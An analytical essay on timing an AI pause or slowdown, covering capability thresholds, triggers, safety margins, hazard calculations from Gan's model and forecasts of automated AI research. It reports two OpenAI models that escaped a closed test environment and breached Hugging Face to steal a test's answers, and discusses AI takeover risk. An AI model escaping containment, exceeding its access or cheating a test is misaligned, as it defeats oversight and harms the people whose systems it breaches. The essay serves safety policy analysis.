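# Slowing AI gradually or pausing early to guard against a mistimed pause

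## Why the timing of an AI pause can go wrong

An AI pause is a period in which developers of the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, stop making them more capable. Supporters want time for safety research, testing and lawmaking before a company builds a system that its staff cannot control or that an attacker could use for mass harm. Many would let development continue until AI approaches a dangerous level of capability, then pause it. But nobody knows what that level is or when the leading companies will reach it.

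Policymakers can pause AI development once, at their best guess of the right moment, or pause earlier than that to leave room for error. They can also gradually slow research, the growth of computing power or the release of new models instead of stopping completely, so that the outcome depends less on a single date. To choose among these options, they need some idea of how harmful a mistimed pause would be.

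### Threshold, trigger and safety margin

On a graph of AI capability over time, progress appears as a rising line. The *threshold* is the capability level beyond which continuing without better safeguards is unacceptably dangerous. Its true position is uncertain, so it should be drawn as a wide band. The *trigger* is the observable condition that starts a pause or slowdown, such as a model's score on a test. The *safety margin*, or buffer, is the distance between the trigger and the estimated threshold. A *pause* completely stops improvements to frontier capabilities for a period, which makes the line flat. A *slowdown* limits how fast capabilities or deployment may advance, without a full stop. A slowdown in capabilities makes the line less steep.

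Suppose, for illustration, that capability rises by one point a month, and that the designers of the policy estimate the threshold at 24 points and set the trigger at 18. Their margin is six points, or six months at this speed. If AI begins to speed up its own development and capability rises by two points a month, the same six points last only three months. If the true threshold is 15 points, developers moving at the original speed cross it three months before they reach the trigger, so there is no margin. Even a correct margin has to cover the delay between the trigger and the actual halt, because someone must run the test, believe the result and get competing companies to act on it.

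A company that halts at 18 points when the true threshold is at 40 has stopped too early. It gives up revenue and part of its lead over rivals, and the public goes without any benefits stronger models would have brought. The politicians who backed the halt may find no support for a second one. Safety researchers get less out of the pause than they could, because they have to study models much weaker than the ones that worry them.

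If a pause comes too late, the dangerous model already exists. Stopping further training doesn't affect the copies already running inside the company, or a thief who has taken the model's weights (the numbers that make it up). This mistake may be irreversible, which is the usual argument for erring on the early side. But a country that has used up its lead at 18 points no longer has it at 24, so pausing too early can make a later, more useful pause too short.

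### Hazard, and where it comes from

To compare the two errors, analysts need a measure of danger that they can add up over time. *Hazard* is the chance per month that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The sum of the monthly hazards is the *cumulative hazard*, written H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

P = 1 − exp(−H).

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe in December counts only if none came before it. Halving H cuts the probability by less than half, and the shortfall is larger when H is high. Halving an H of 0.12 cuts the probability nearly in half, from 11 percent to about 6, but halving an H of about 1.386 cuts it by only a third, from 75 percent to 50.

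Hazard has two sources, which a pause affects differently. *State hazard* is the danger from having a model of a given capability in operation, and it accumulates over time. For example, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research system, broke out of a closed test environment. They then breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. A ban imposed the week before on training stronger models would not have prevented this. OpenAI responded by deactivating and encrypting the research model and restricting access to it.

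*Step hazard* is the danger from advancing to a stronger model, and it accumulates as models gain capability. The standard worry is that a model with a hidden fault will help train its successor. David Krueger, an AI researcher whom Nolan interviewed, called it "insane" to hand that process over to a system that is not clearly aligned, meaning its goals may differ from those its developers intended.

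A pause holds step hazard at zero while it lasts, but state hazard continues for as long as the existing models stay in use. If state hazard is 0.005 a month and step hazard is 0.02 per point of capability (both figures are invented), climbing six points adds 0.12 to H at any speed. If developers slow down and take 24 months instead of six, the 18 extra months add 0.09 of state hazard. If we count only the danger up to the top of the climb and assume that research leaves the state hazard unchanged, the slower climb is safer only if safety work in those extra months removes more than 0.09 of the 0.12. Much of the dispute over timing is about when extra time would be productive enough to justify the added hazard.

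### How far AI had automated AI research by late 2026

Most recent arguments about when to pause depend on AI's ability to build better AI, because it could greatly speed up AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called *Automated Coder*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *takeoff period* runs from that milestone to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Even if Automated Coder is not itself the danger threshold, it is useful to policy designers because a margin of several months before that threshold could shrink to weeks once takeoff is under way.

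The forecasts of its arrival give some idea of how wide the band on the graph is. In August 2026 the three forecasters, all assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, had these dates:

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
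| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasters are colleagues who share a model and most of their data. Their individual estimates also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August, a government that had planned a pause around his median at the start of the year would have been off by about two years.

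AI companies report fast automation of their own research and development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, aims for a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its next generation autonomously.

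The evidence conflicts on whether all this makes AI improve faster. In a study of software developers, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that AI sped up coding by 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff put their own speed-up at four times on average. Lifland and his co-authors cite both numbers, and Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of two times.

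Fist and colleagues noted in August that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in overall AI capability, while Anthropic's benchmarking placed its newest models on a steeper trend. They added that if computing power runs short or each further discovery takes more effort, even full automation might only maintain the present trend.

Better evidence came in November, though only for one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's recent progress on well-specified tasks was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI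 accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive of its model's forecasts had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 percent. The forecasters revised their views in response, and all of them now expected an AI able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

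AI often progresses faster than forecasters expect. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that most groups had underestimated it, superforecasters most of all. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. If this pattern holds, a designer who relies on a typical forecast should worry somewhat more about starting late.

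People can disagree even about whether a threshold has already been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (a trigger, in the terms used above). In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it sets at twice the earlier pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic had probably already met it.

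### Three arguments about when to slow down

In March 2023 Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In a sympathetic reply on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one writer asked what anybody would do with the six months, and pointed out that hardly any company apart from OpenAI could train a larger model in that time. The writer thought it would matter most to pause when the next model could make humans obsolete, and valued an early pause mainly as preparation for recognising that moment. The writer also favoured slowing development immediately and slowing it further later.

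When effective altruists debated pausing later that year, no participant defended the simple six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. Several preferred to pause just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate, calls this a "surgical pause". The weakness of this plan is that people may not know when AI is about to become dangerous. Its supporters proposed being very conservative about the date, but they did not say how large a safety margin to leave.

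In the second case, from July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities might soon advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. More than 1,300 had signed by early August. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, though headlines about a slowdown made the request sound stronger. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause."

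The signatories wanted to act early because the tools for slowing AI take time to build. If they are right that these tools do not exist, a government that recognized the right moment to pause today could not act on it. Fist and colleagues also supported preparation, but complained that "pacing" was vague enough to cover many different policies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points to another problem in its headline, which is that no company can stop alone without falling behind its rivals.

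Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause had made "little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying the dangers of AI on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had changed his mind about slowing down partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him what a misaligned group of AI agents would do, and he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He still did not want to halt training, but he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

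Amodei's account of 2023 is open to doubt. *Planned Obsolescence* had called that time a golden age for alignment work because models had become powerful enough for useful experiments, and Amodei said much the same of the models of 2026. Each new generation will probably be more instructive than the one before, so this argument can always be used to justify waiting a little longer, and it cannot by itself show when to pause. Amodei also claims that the danger is now close, which depends on the evidence about acceleration. Others objected to Amodei being the one to make the case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race is dangerous but noted that Amodei's company was winning it, and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

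By the end of 2026, the debate had moved from whether to slow AI development to how sharply to slow it. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". The next day, Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that researchers will need many years of slowdown, rather than a year or two, to know with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. On that estimate, a pause that began in December 2026 would not be early.

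## Estimating what is lost when a pause starts too early or too late

Comparing the two mistakes numerically requires knowing how fast the danger grows as AI improves and how much safety researchers learn during a pause. Nobody has measured either. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes values for both and calculates the results. His model covers a single leading company during the takeoff period, which starts at Automated Coder, so it can be used to compare pauses that begin during takeoff but not to assess earlier ones.

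### How the model works

The company's stock of computing power, or compute, doubles every six months. At full speed, meaning without regulation, the company uses 45 percent of its compute for serving customers, 50 percent for capability research (building stronger models) and 5 percent for safety research.

Capability research raises an index of capability, F, from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at the end of takeoff. Quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its speed. Gan also assumes that, with the same compute, help from the company's own models makes research ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. Compute grows eightfold over an 18-month takeoff, which by itself makes research about 2.8 times as fast, so the two effects together make it about 28 times as fast. As a result, the company takes 15 months to get through the lower half of the capability range and three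 months to get through the upper half.

In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies every hazard by exp(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves the danger. In the basic version, lessons from a weak AI model protect the company just as well against a strong one. Half of the usual learning comes from watching AI models the company has already deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety, so a company that put all its compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

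The hazard at any moment is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of capability growth] × exp(−S),

where h is the state hazard per month and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The sum over the takeoff period is the cumulative hazard H.

### Whose judgments the numbers are

Gan took his main inputs from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. In that example, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. The group also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. It gave the takeoff and risk figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment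 is.

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan notes that Greenblatt (2025) also gave 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. Other estimates Gan cites are much lower. A group of forecasters put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5 to 10 percent.

Gan himself chose how the hazard varies with capability. He places three quarters of the full-speed cumulative hazard in the upper half of the capability range, which at full speed corresponds to the last three months of takeoff. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start of takeoff to 1.20 at the end, a rate that would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month. He also splits the full-speed hazard evenly between state and step hazard.

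Gan's least secure step is setting the productivity of safety research. The AI Futures Project gave its 40 percent risk estimate for a system of assessors and risk caps. Gan treats that figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and solves for the productivity that would produce it. The answer is 0.0861 a month, which means that a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The 40 percent risk after an immediate pause is therefore an assumption of the model and not evidence that such a pause would work. The AI Futures Project also wants its system to slow AI mostly late in takeoff, so an early pause might achieve more or less than that system would.

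### The value of a month's delay

Suppose that the company stops improving its models for a month, then resumes exactly the path it would otherwise have followed. Three quantities determine whether the month was worth it:

- m, the safety knowledge that researchers gain in a month;
- A, the cumulative hazard still ahead on the original path;
- w, the hazard of standing still, which is the state hazard of the current model after existing safety knowledge has reduced it.

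The month adds w to cumulative hazard, because the current model stays in operation. The new knowledge cuts all later hazard by a fraction of about m, which saves mA. The net saving from a month's delay is

v = mA − w.

At the start of takeoff, A is 1.386 (the cumulative hazard for a 75 percent risk), m is 0.0861 and w is 0.0024. So v = 0.119 − 0.002 = 0.117, and a one-month pause lowers the risk from 75 to 72 percent.

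Each further month of a pause does less than the month before. The research removes a fraction of a danger that earlier research has already reduced, and the model that is standing still also becomes safer. Gan shows that a pause of δ months lowers cumulative hazard by

v × [1 − exp(−mδ)] / m.

For a 12-month pause at the usual safety share, v is multiplied by 7.48, so the 12 months count as about seven and a half. At the start of takeoff, v is 0.117, so the pause lowers H by 7.48 × 0.117 = 0.875. H falls from 1.386 to 0.511, which corresponds to a risk of 40 percent.

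If v is positive, any pause helps, and a longer one helps more. If v is negative, any pause makes catastrophe more likely. A company that cares only about this risk should therefore pause for as long as its lead over rivals allows, or not at all.

As takeoff continues, v falls because less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce and because the model the company would be holding becomes more dangerous. At the usual safety share, v turns negative at month 15.9, and pausing no longer helps. If the company moves its capability-research compute to safety for the length of the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns half as fast as usual, and pausing helps only until month 14.8.

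The formula can also be rearranged to show how effective safety research must be, since a pause helps when m is greater than w/A. Gan's formulas imply that a month of research must remove 0.2 percent of later hazard to justify a pause at the start, 0.8 percent at month 10, 4.8 percent at month 15, and 24 percent at month 17. Gan's fitted value of 8.3 percent is a guess, but an early pause would still be justified if the true value were a tenth of that.

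### What a two-month error costs

The table below compares 12-month pauses that begin on different dates. In the middle columns the company keeps its usual safety share, and in the last column it moves capability-research compute to safety. Gan published only the risks in the first row, and the rest are calculated from his formulas.

| Pause begins in month | Capability reached (0 to 1) | Value of a month, v | Risk left, usual safety share | Risk left, research compute moved to safety |
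|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.117 | 40% | 15% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.106 | 45% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.100 | 47% | 25% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.088 | 52% | 31% |
| 13 | 0.35 | 0.078 | 55% | 36% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.039 | 67% | 50% |
| 17 | 0.75 | −0.126 | 90% | 81% |
| No pause | – | – | 75% | 75% |

In the row for month 15, the hazard still ahead is 1.048 and standing still adds 0.0514 a month, so v = 0.0902 − 0.0514 = 0.039. The pause lowers H by 7.48 × 0.039 = 0.29, from 1.386 to 1.095, which leaves a risk of 67 percent. At month 17, only 0.661 of hazard is still ahead, but standing still adds 0.183 a month. The pause then raises H to 2.33, because the company spends a year with a very dangerous model and gains knowledge when there is little hazard left for it to reduce.

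Delaying a pause adds little risk at first. Moving the start from month 0 to month 10 raises the remaining risk by seven points, while moving it from month 15 to month 17 raises it by 24. A small timing error therefore adds much more risk when the pause is planned for a late date.

Suppose policymakers plan to start a pause in a given month but are equally likely to start two months early or two months late. If they aim for month 15, they start at month 13 or month 17, and the average risk is (55 + 90)/2, or about 73 percent, barely better than no pause. If they aim for month 10, they start at month 8 or month 12, and the average risk is about 48 percent. With perfect timing, the risk would be 67 percent for the late plan and 47 percent for the early plan, so the timing error adds six points to the late plan's risk and less than one to the early plan's.

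A two-month error in timing a pause is modest. Forecasts of when Automated Coder will arrive differ by years, and although it would be easier to judge when to pause after that milestone, the company would still have to recognize how far into takeoff it was. Yet between months 15 and 17, the company crosses a quarter of the whole capability range.

These results do not depend closely on the productivity that Gan fitted. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, he varied the judgment about what a pause achieves, which moved the fitted productivity between 0.060 and 0.117 a month. In his formulas, an immediate pause leaves 50 percent risk at the lower value and 30 percent at the higher. At the lower value, aiming for month 15 with a two-month error leaves an average risk of 78 percent, which is worse than no pause, and aiming for month 10 leaves 57 percent. At the higher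 value, the averages are 67 and 40 percent.

The late plan looks worse if the starting risk is lower. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent and every hazard shrinks in proportion, the same two-month error leaves an average risk of 27 percent for a pause planned for month 15, which is more dangerous than doing nothing, and 13 percent for one planned for month 10. The harm is less visible in the original scenario because a probability that starts at 75 percent has little room to rise.

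### Whether safety research is worth more early or late

Critics of early pauses argue that a month of research at the start of takeoff is worth less than a month near the end. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), gives the fullest argument for waiting. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, he writes, safety researchers can study only its precursors and do not know which algorithms and designs will matter. Once they have AGI, they can run it in a confined setting, probe how it fails and use its abilities to speed up their work. He calls this a "safety windfall". He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out.

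In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. In some, he would even speed up the approach to AGI to reach the productive stage sooner. He considers only the interests of people alive today, more of whom die from disease and old age with every year of delay. Someone who gives weight to future generations would accept longer delays.

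The AI Futures Project also thinks time is most valuable late in takeoff, when moving too fast is riskier and smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. Amodei's comparison of 2023 models to bacteria supports this view, since it implies that researchers learn little about dangerous systems from much weaker ones.

Gan tests this objection on a 12-month pause that moves compute from capability research to safety. In one variation, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff. In another, half of the knowledge gained at the start has lost its value by the end.

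| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Cut in risk if the pause starts at once | Cut in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

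Rising research productivity alone does not justify delaying a pause. Even if productivity triples by month 18, at month 15 it is only about 1.7 times its starting level, because capability climbs so late. By then, a company at full speed has run a 29 percent chance of catastrophe, which no later discovery can undo. For a pause at the usual safety share, productivity at month 15 would have to be about 3.8 times its starting level to make up for the delay.

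Waiting does help when research improves and early knowledge also fades. The best start is then month 9.2, but a company that pauses at once, about nine months too early, still cuts the risk by 44.8 points instead of 47.9. Even the best start comes early in the company's progress, since it has covered less than a fifth of the capability range by then.

Gan does not say what happens in this case if the pause comes too late, but his formulas can be used to estimate it. The risk is 30 percent for an immediate pause and 27 percent at the best date. It rises to about 40 percent for a pause at month 15 and to about two thirds at month 17. So even under the assumptions that favor waiting, pausing too late adds far more risk than pausing too early.

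A slower takeoff gives somewhat more reason to wait. When Gan doubles the takeoff's length to 36 months and keeps both changes, the best time to start the pause is month 26.1, which cuts the risk by 50.0 points, compared with 43.8 for starting immediately. If knowledge does not fade, starting immediately is still best.

A smooth tripling is a mild version of what Bostrom has in mind. Suppose instead that safety research becomes ten times as productive as soon as researchers have a sufficiently advanced model. Waiting for this jump is worthwhile only if it comes before most of the danger. If it comes at month 15 and the company pauses then, calculation gives a risk of 33 percent, compared with 40 percent for an immediate pause at the usual safety share. If it comes at month 17, the risk with a pause at that point is 61 percent, because the company has already run a 52 percent chance of catastrophe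 by then.

This points to a deeper disagreement about when catastrophe can happen. In Bostrom's basic model, AI becomes dangerous when a company launches it, so the company can build AGI and study it for a year with no risk beyond ordinary mortality. He also considers a version in which the world becomes more dangerous as soon as AGI exists, but there he only doubles the annual death rate, to one in 20. In Gan's model, the danger builds up while the company trains and operates each AI system, and at month 17 the hazard of standing still is more than 40 times as high as in that second version of Bostrom's. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports Gan's assumption that AI can be dangerous before release, because one of the models responsible was an unreleased research system. It doesn't show that the hazard is anywhere near as large as Gan assumes.

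### What the advantage of an early start depends on

The most important assumption is that early safety knowledge carries over to stronger models. Suppose knowledge from a pause at month 15 keeps all its value, while knowledge from an earlier pause immediately loses part of its value. In this calculation, with pauses at the usual safety share, an immediate start still beats month 15 if a quarter of its lessons remain useful, and a start at month 10 beats month 15 if a third do. But an immediate start beats month 10 only if more than three quarters of its lessons remain useful. Doubts about carry-over are therefore a good reason to wait some months into takeoff, but a weak reason to wait until capabilities are rising steeply.

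There is little evidence on how much early knowledge carries over to later models. If Amodei is right about 2023, much of what researchers could have learned then would be of little use on today's models. Takeoff might change what AI can do even more, so assuming that half of the early knowledge carries over could be optimistic. But Gan starts from an AI that already writes all of a company's software, which is much closer to the systems that worry people than anything available in 2023.

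The steep losses from a late pause also depend on the company continuing to run its most dangerous model. It could shut the model down instead, as OpenAI did with its research system. If that removed all hazard during the pause without slowing safety research, a pause at month 17 would leave a 62 percent risk instead of 90 percent. Aiming for month 15 with a two-month error would leave 54 percent on average, and aiming for month 10 would leave 43 percent. The early date would still be better, but a late pause could no longer make things worse. In practice, researchers would lose some of what they hoped to learn from the model, and the company would have to be sure that no copy was still running elsewhere. A plan for a late pause should therefore cover what happens to existing models as well as how to stop the next one.

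Gan's basic version also assumes that the danger ends with takeoff, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues, safety knowledge gained near the end of takeoff reduces the risk in the years that follow, and Gan finds that a late delay can then be worthwhile. He also assumes that the company resumes at its old pace, although its compute will have grown during the pause and could let it catch up.

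Starting early loses little in Gan's model partly because he assumes that a company always obeys the rule and that nobody loses patience. Bostrom warns that an early pause that seems pointless could turn people against a later one. A 12-month pause also uses up the whole lead that Gan allows.

The AI Futures Project values late delay most, but it is confident that aggressive slowing should begin at roughly Automated Coder, which is month 0 in Gan's model. Its members disagree about starting earlier. In August 2026, some thought starting immediately would clearly be good, while others thought it would be neutral or only weakly good. An earlier start adds more time before Automated Coder than during takeoff, so its value depends on how much of the danger comes before that milestone.

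## Choosing how far below the estimated threshold to set the trigger

Gan's results support starting a pause well before the danger rises steeply, but a policy designer still has to decide how many months before the forecast date to start it. That number depends mainly on how uncertain the forecast is and how much worse it is to be late than early.

Suppose forecasters expect AI to reach the threshold in 24 months, and their uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six months. There is then about a two-thirds chance, by their estimate, that AI gets there between month 18 and month 30. Let F(t) be the probability that AI has reached the threshold by month t, and f(t) the probability per month of reaching it at that moment. Assume for now that development halts as soon as the designer wants it to.

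### Two rules for the date of the halt

Suppose each month of development past the threshold does harm h, and each month of halting before it costs c in lost progress. (This h is a cost, not the state hazard in Gan's model.) Now consider halting one month later. With probability F(t), AI has already crossed the threshold and the extra month costs h. With probability 1 − F(t), it has not, and the extra month saves c. The best date is the one at which the two balance:

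h × F(t) = c × [1 − F(t)], so F(t) = c / (c + h).

Under this *quantile rule*, development halts when the chance of already being late reaches c/(c + h). If being late is 19 times as bad as being early, that chance is 1/20, or 5 percent. A normal distribution reaches 5 percent at 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. With a mean of 24 months and a standard deviation of 6, the halt comes at month 24 − 1.645 × 6 ≈ 14.1. If being late is only four times as bad, the chance is 20 percent and the halt comes at about month 19.

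If each month of halting too late is 19 times as bad as a month of halting too early, halting at month 14.1 has an expected loss equal to 12.4 months of progress, about ten of which come from halting before the threshold. Halting at the estimated threshold, month 24, has an expected loss of 48 months. If halting late is only 4 times as bad, the expected loss is 8.4 months at the optimal trigger for that ratio and 12 at the estimated threshold, so halting at the estimate is a much smaller mistake.

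The quantile rule suits a danger that builds up for as long as development continues. But some harm happens all at once. If a thief copies the weights of a dangerous model, for instance, another month of lateness may add little. Suppose that any lateness costs a fixed loss L. Halting a month later now adds this loss only if AI crosses the threshold in that particular month, so the balance is

L × f(t) = c × [1 − F(t)], or f(t) / [1 − F(t)] = c / L.

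The left side is again a hazard, but of crossing the threshold rather than of the catastrophe itself. Under this *hazard-rate rule*, if the loss is worth 100 months of progress, the time to halt is when the chance of crossing reaches 1 percent a month, at about month 12.2. If a late halt causes a loss worth 100 months of progress at once, plus another 19 for each month it is late, the best date is month 11.2.

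The table gives the best date for a range of costs, with the original uncertainty and with twice as much.

| Cost of lateness, in months of progress | Halt if the standard deviation is 6 months | Halt if it is 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 per month late | month 19.0 | month 13.9 |
| 19 per month late | month 14.1 | month 4.3 |
| 99 per month late | month 10.0 | date already past |
| 20, however late | month 18.2 | month 20.0 |
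| 100, however late | month 12.2 | month 5.0 |
| 1,000, however late | month 6.6 | date already past |

Under the quantile rule, the margin is a fixed number of standard deviations, so doubling the uncertainty doubles the margin. Under the hazard-rate rule, greater uncertainty is a reason to halt earlier only if the loss from halting late is large enough. For a loss of 100 months, doubling the uncertainty raises the margin from 11.8 months to 19. For a loss of 20 months, it shrinks the margin from 5.8 months to 4, because the crossing is then spread over so many months that halting in any one of them avoids little risk.

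The quantile rule can also bring forecasters closer to agreement. In August, the AI Futures Project forecasters' median dates for Automated Coder were 26 months apart, but their dates for a 10 percent chance were only five months apart. If Automated Coder were the threshold and halting too late were nine times as bad as halting too early, they would nearly agree on when to halt. Their forecasts also have a much longer tail on the late side, so a designer should look at the early part of the distribution rather than its overall spread.

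### From the halt back to the trigger

The post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives three reasons to set the trigger below the estimated threshold: a company may fail to bring out everything its model can do, it may need months of warning, and later techniques may get more out of the same model.

METR has calculated a similar allowance. It measures an AI model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model completes half the time. In November 2025, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and projected how high the figure for OpenAI's models might be in six months. It started the projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using similar models internally before the release, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projected range, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most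 projection methods would give less than 20 hours, which it considered too low for the kinds of catastrophe it was assessing. It could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, and it relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI.

Testing also takes time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a model typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR may publish results much later or skip a model. The next table adds up an illustrative allowance, in which the 60 days come from METR and the other figures are assumptions.

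| Source of delay | Assumption | Average delay, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Models in internal use before outsiders test them | 60 days | 2.0 |
| Waiting for the next test | One test every three months | 1.5 |
| Running and checking the test | Two weeks | 0.5 |
| Capability that the test misses | True time horizon 1.5 times the measured one, doubling every four months | 2.3 |
| Getting companies to halt | One month | 1.0 |
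| Total | | 7.3 |

The designer must subtract the whole average delay, which moves the trigger from month 14.1 to month 6.8. Uncertainty about the delay moves the trigger less. If the delay's standard deviation is three months and the delay is unrelated to the threshold's date, the combined standard deviation is √(6² + 3²) = 6.7 months, and the trigger moves to month 5.7. More than half of the resulting 18-month margin covers uncertainty about when AI reaches the threshold, and most of the rest covers delays that better testing and faster decisions could shorten.

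The allowance for missed capability is hard to estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If time horizons double every four months, that factor equals almost five months of progress. These measurements are therefore better at showing how fast AI is approaching a threshold than how close it is.

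### Why a margin in months covers more capability when AI speeds up

The faster AI improves, the more its capability grows during each month of delay. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR updated its estimates, the post *METR Time Horizons* put the current pace at tenfold a year.

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours (an invented figure), the test understates the time horizon by a factor of 1.5, as before, and the other delays add up to five months. At the older pace, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.64 in five months, so the trigger should be a measured time horizon of 40 / (1.5 × 1.64), or about 16 hours. At tenfold a year, it grows by a factor of 2.6, and the trigger falls to about 10 hours. A designer who kept the 16-hour trigger at this faster pace would have 2.6 months to act instead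 of five. It is therefore safer to fix the margin in months and recalculate the trigger whenever the pace changes.

The trigger must also lie within the range that the tests can measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If better tests do not arrive in time, the designer may have to set the trigger earlier, at the last point the existing tests can measure.

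*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it, so that evaluators can follow a model's progress. It also recommends that experts agree on the threshold while they design the test, not after they see the results. Agreeing early matters even more when the trigger is set well below the threshold, because a company that reaches it can truthfully say that its model is probably not dangerous yet.

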